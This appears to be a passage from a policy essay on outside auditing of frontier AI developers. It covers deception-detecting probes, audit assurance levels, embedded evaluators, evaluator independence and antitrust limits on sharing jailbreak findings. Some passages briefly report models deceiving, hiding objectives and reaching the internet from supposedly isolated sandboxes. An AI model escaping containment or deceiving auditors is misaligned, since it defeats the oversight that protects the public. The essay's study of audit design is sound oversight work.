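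In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers needed access to activations and a set of labelled examples, which independent evaluators usually lack. The result is promising, but it concerns lies the researchers already knew about, and a probe trained on known lies might miss a hidden objective that nobody has thought to look for. Seth and Sankarapu say that research on models' internals is not yet mature enough to close the gap.

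Their term "audit gap" means the difference between the access that a rule's claims assume and the access verifiers can get. They rate the gap worse under California's SB 53 than under Europe's AI Act. The gap in Europe has probably narrowed since they wrote in May, because in July the Commission gained the right to ask for the same access that a developer's employees have.

### Proposals for deeper access

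*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

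Auditors would examine training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and interview staff. To protect secrets, only part of the team might see certain documents, on the company's premises. Each conclusion would expire when the assumptions behind it no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. The paper also proposes that a non-profit body oversee the auditors, using standards approved by the government. Auditors who follow best practice would have safe harbours.

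In September, Amodei proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would be inside the company for longer than a few days of testing. Anthropic says their access would be comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They could watch training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. With this access, METR might have noticed the missing transcripts on its first day at OpenAI. OpenAI quickly made the same commitment.

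On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page accord, the companies pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, NPR reports. The accord is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could arguably comply by hiring an ordinary consultancy for a week. The clause therefore adds little to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised, though it matters more for signatories that had made no such promise.

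By mid-October, little of this was in operation. Anthropic had named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what access Faculty would have and how it would report. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits. OpenAI was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Incident reviews were further along than permanent embedding, since METR had begun investigating Anthropic's break-ins.

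### The weaknesses of access by invitation

A developer that admits outside evaluators by agreement can choose them and later stop inviting them. OpenAI promised in August to have government agencies and "select" safety organisations test Astra, and made the selection itself. The Next Web reported that Anthropic skipped AISI's pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that expects to need access to future models has a reason to soften its report.

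Evaluators also depend on company staff to explain what the records mean. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. CNBC quotes Balesni as writing that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Such fear could make embedded evaluators less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Agreements should state what staff may tell evaluators without asking a manager first.

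There are also few qualified evaluators. CNBC describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that now have to serve some of the world's richest companies. One measure under discussion would stop a team embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would help protect trade secrets, but the six companies that signed the accord would then need six separate teams. It would also keep evaluators from directly comparing companies.

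Accenture's case shows how hard it is to find an evaluator that is both large and independent. Anthropic will pay it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, which also calls for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Faculty's staff may do honest work, but a critical report could cost Accenture, their parent company, far more than the evaluation fee. It would be better for all developers to pay into a fund and for an independent body to assign the evaluators.

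Every additional organisation that holds an unguarded model is another place where it can escape or leak. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its test conditions in July were deliberately permissive. OpenAI has also described a case where models reached the internet from an environment at Irregular that was meant to be isolated. These are good reasons to set security requirements for evaluators, but not to exclude them, since OpenAI's own sandbox also failed. Developers could host the riskiest tests themselves while evaluators control the questions and keep their own records.

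### Can rivals share what evaluators find?

A flaw in one developer's model often affects other developers' models, so a useful agreement would let an evaluator warn those developers. US antitrust law complicates this because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that a proposed bill would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security risks.

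Telling a rival how a jailbreak works seems unlikely to harm competition. The risk is greater if two companies agree to delay their models until both have fixed it, since customers would have to wait for both products. A law could protect the exchange of technical findings while leaving joint decisions about prices and release dates under ordinary competition law. Companies that want to coordinate a delay for safety reasons should need a government agency's approval.

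Anthropic and OpenAI have shared findings without such a law. In August 2025 they published tests of each other's public models, for which both had relaxed some external safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well on jailbreak tests. Publication reduces the antitrust concern because everyone, including smaller competitors, gets the information. But it is a poor way to share a jailbreak that still works. An evaluator's contract could instead let it send the technique to every affected developer without naming the company where it found the flaw.
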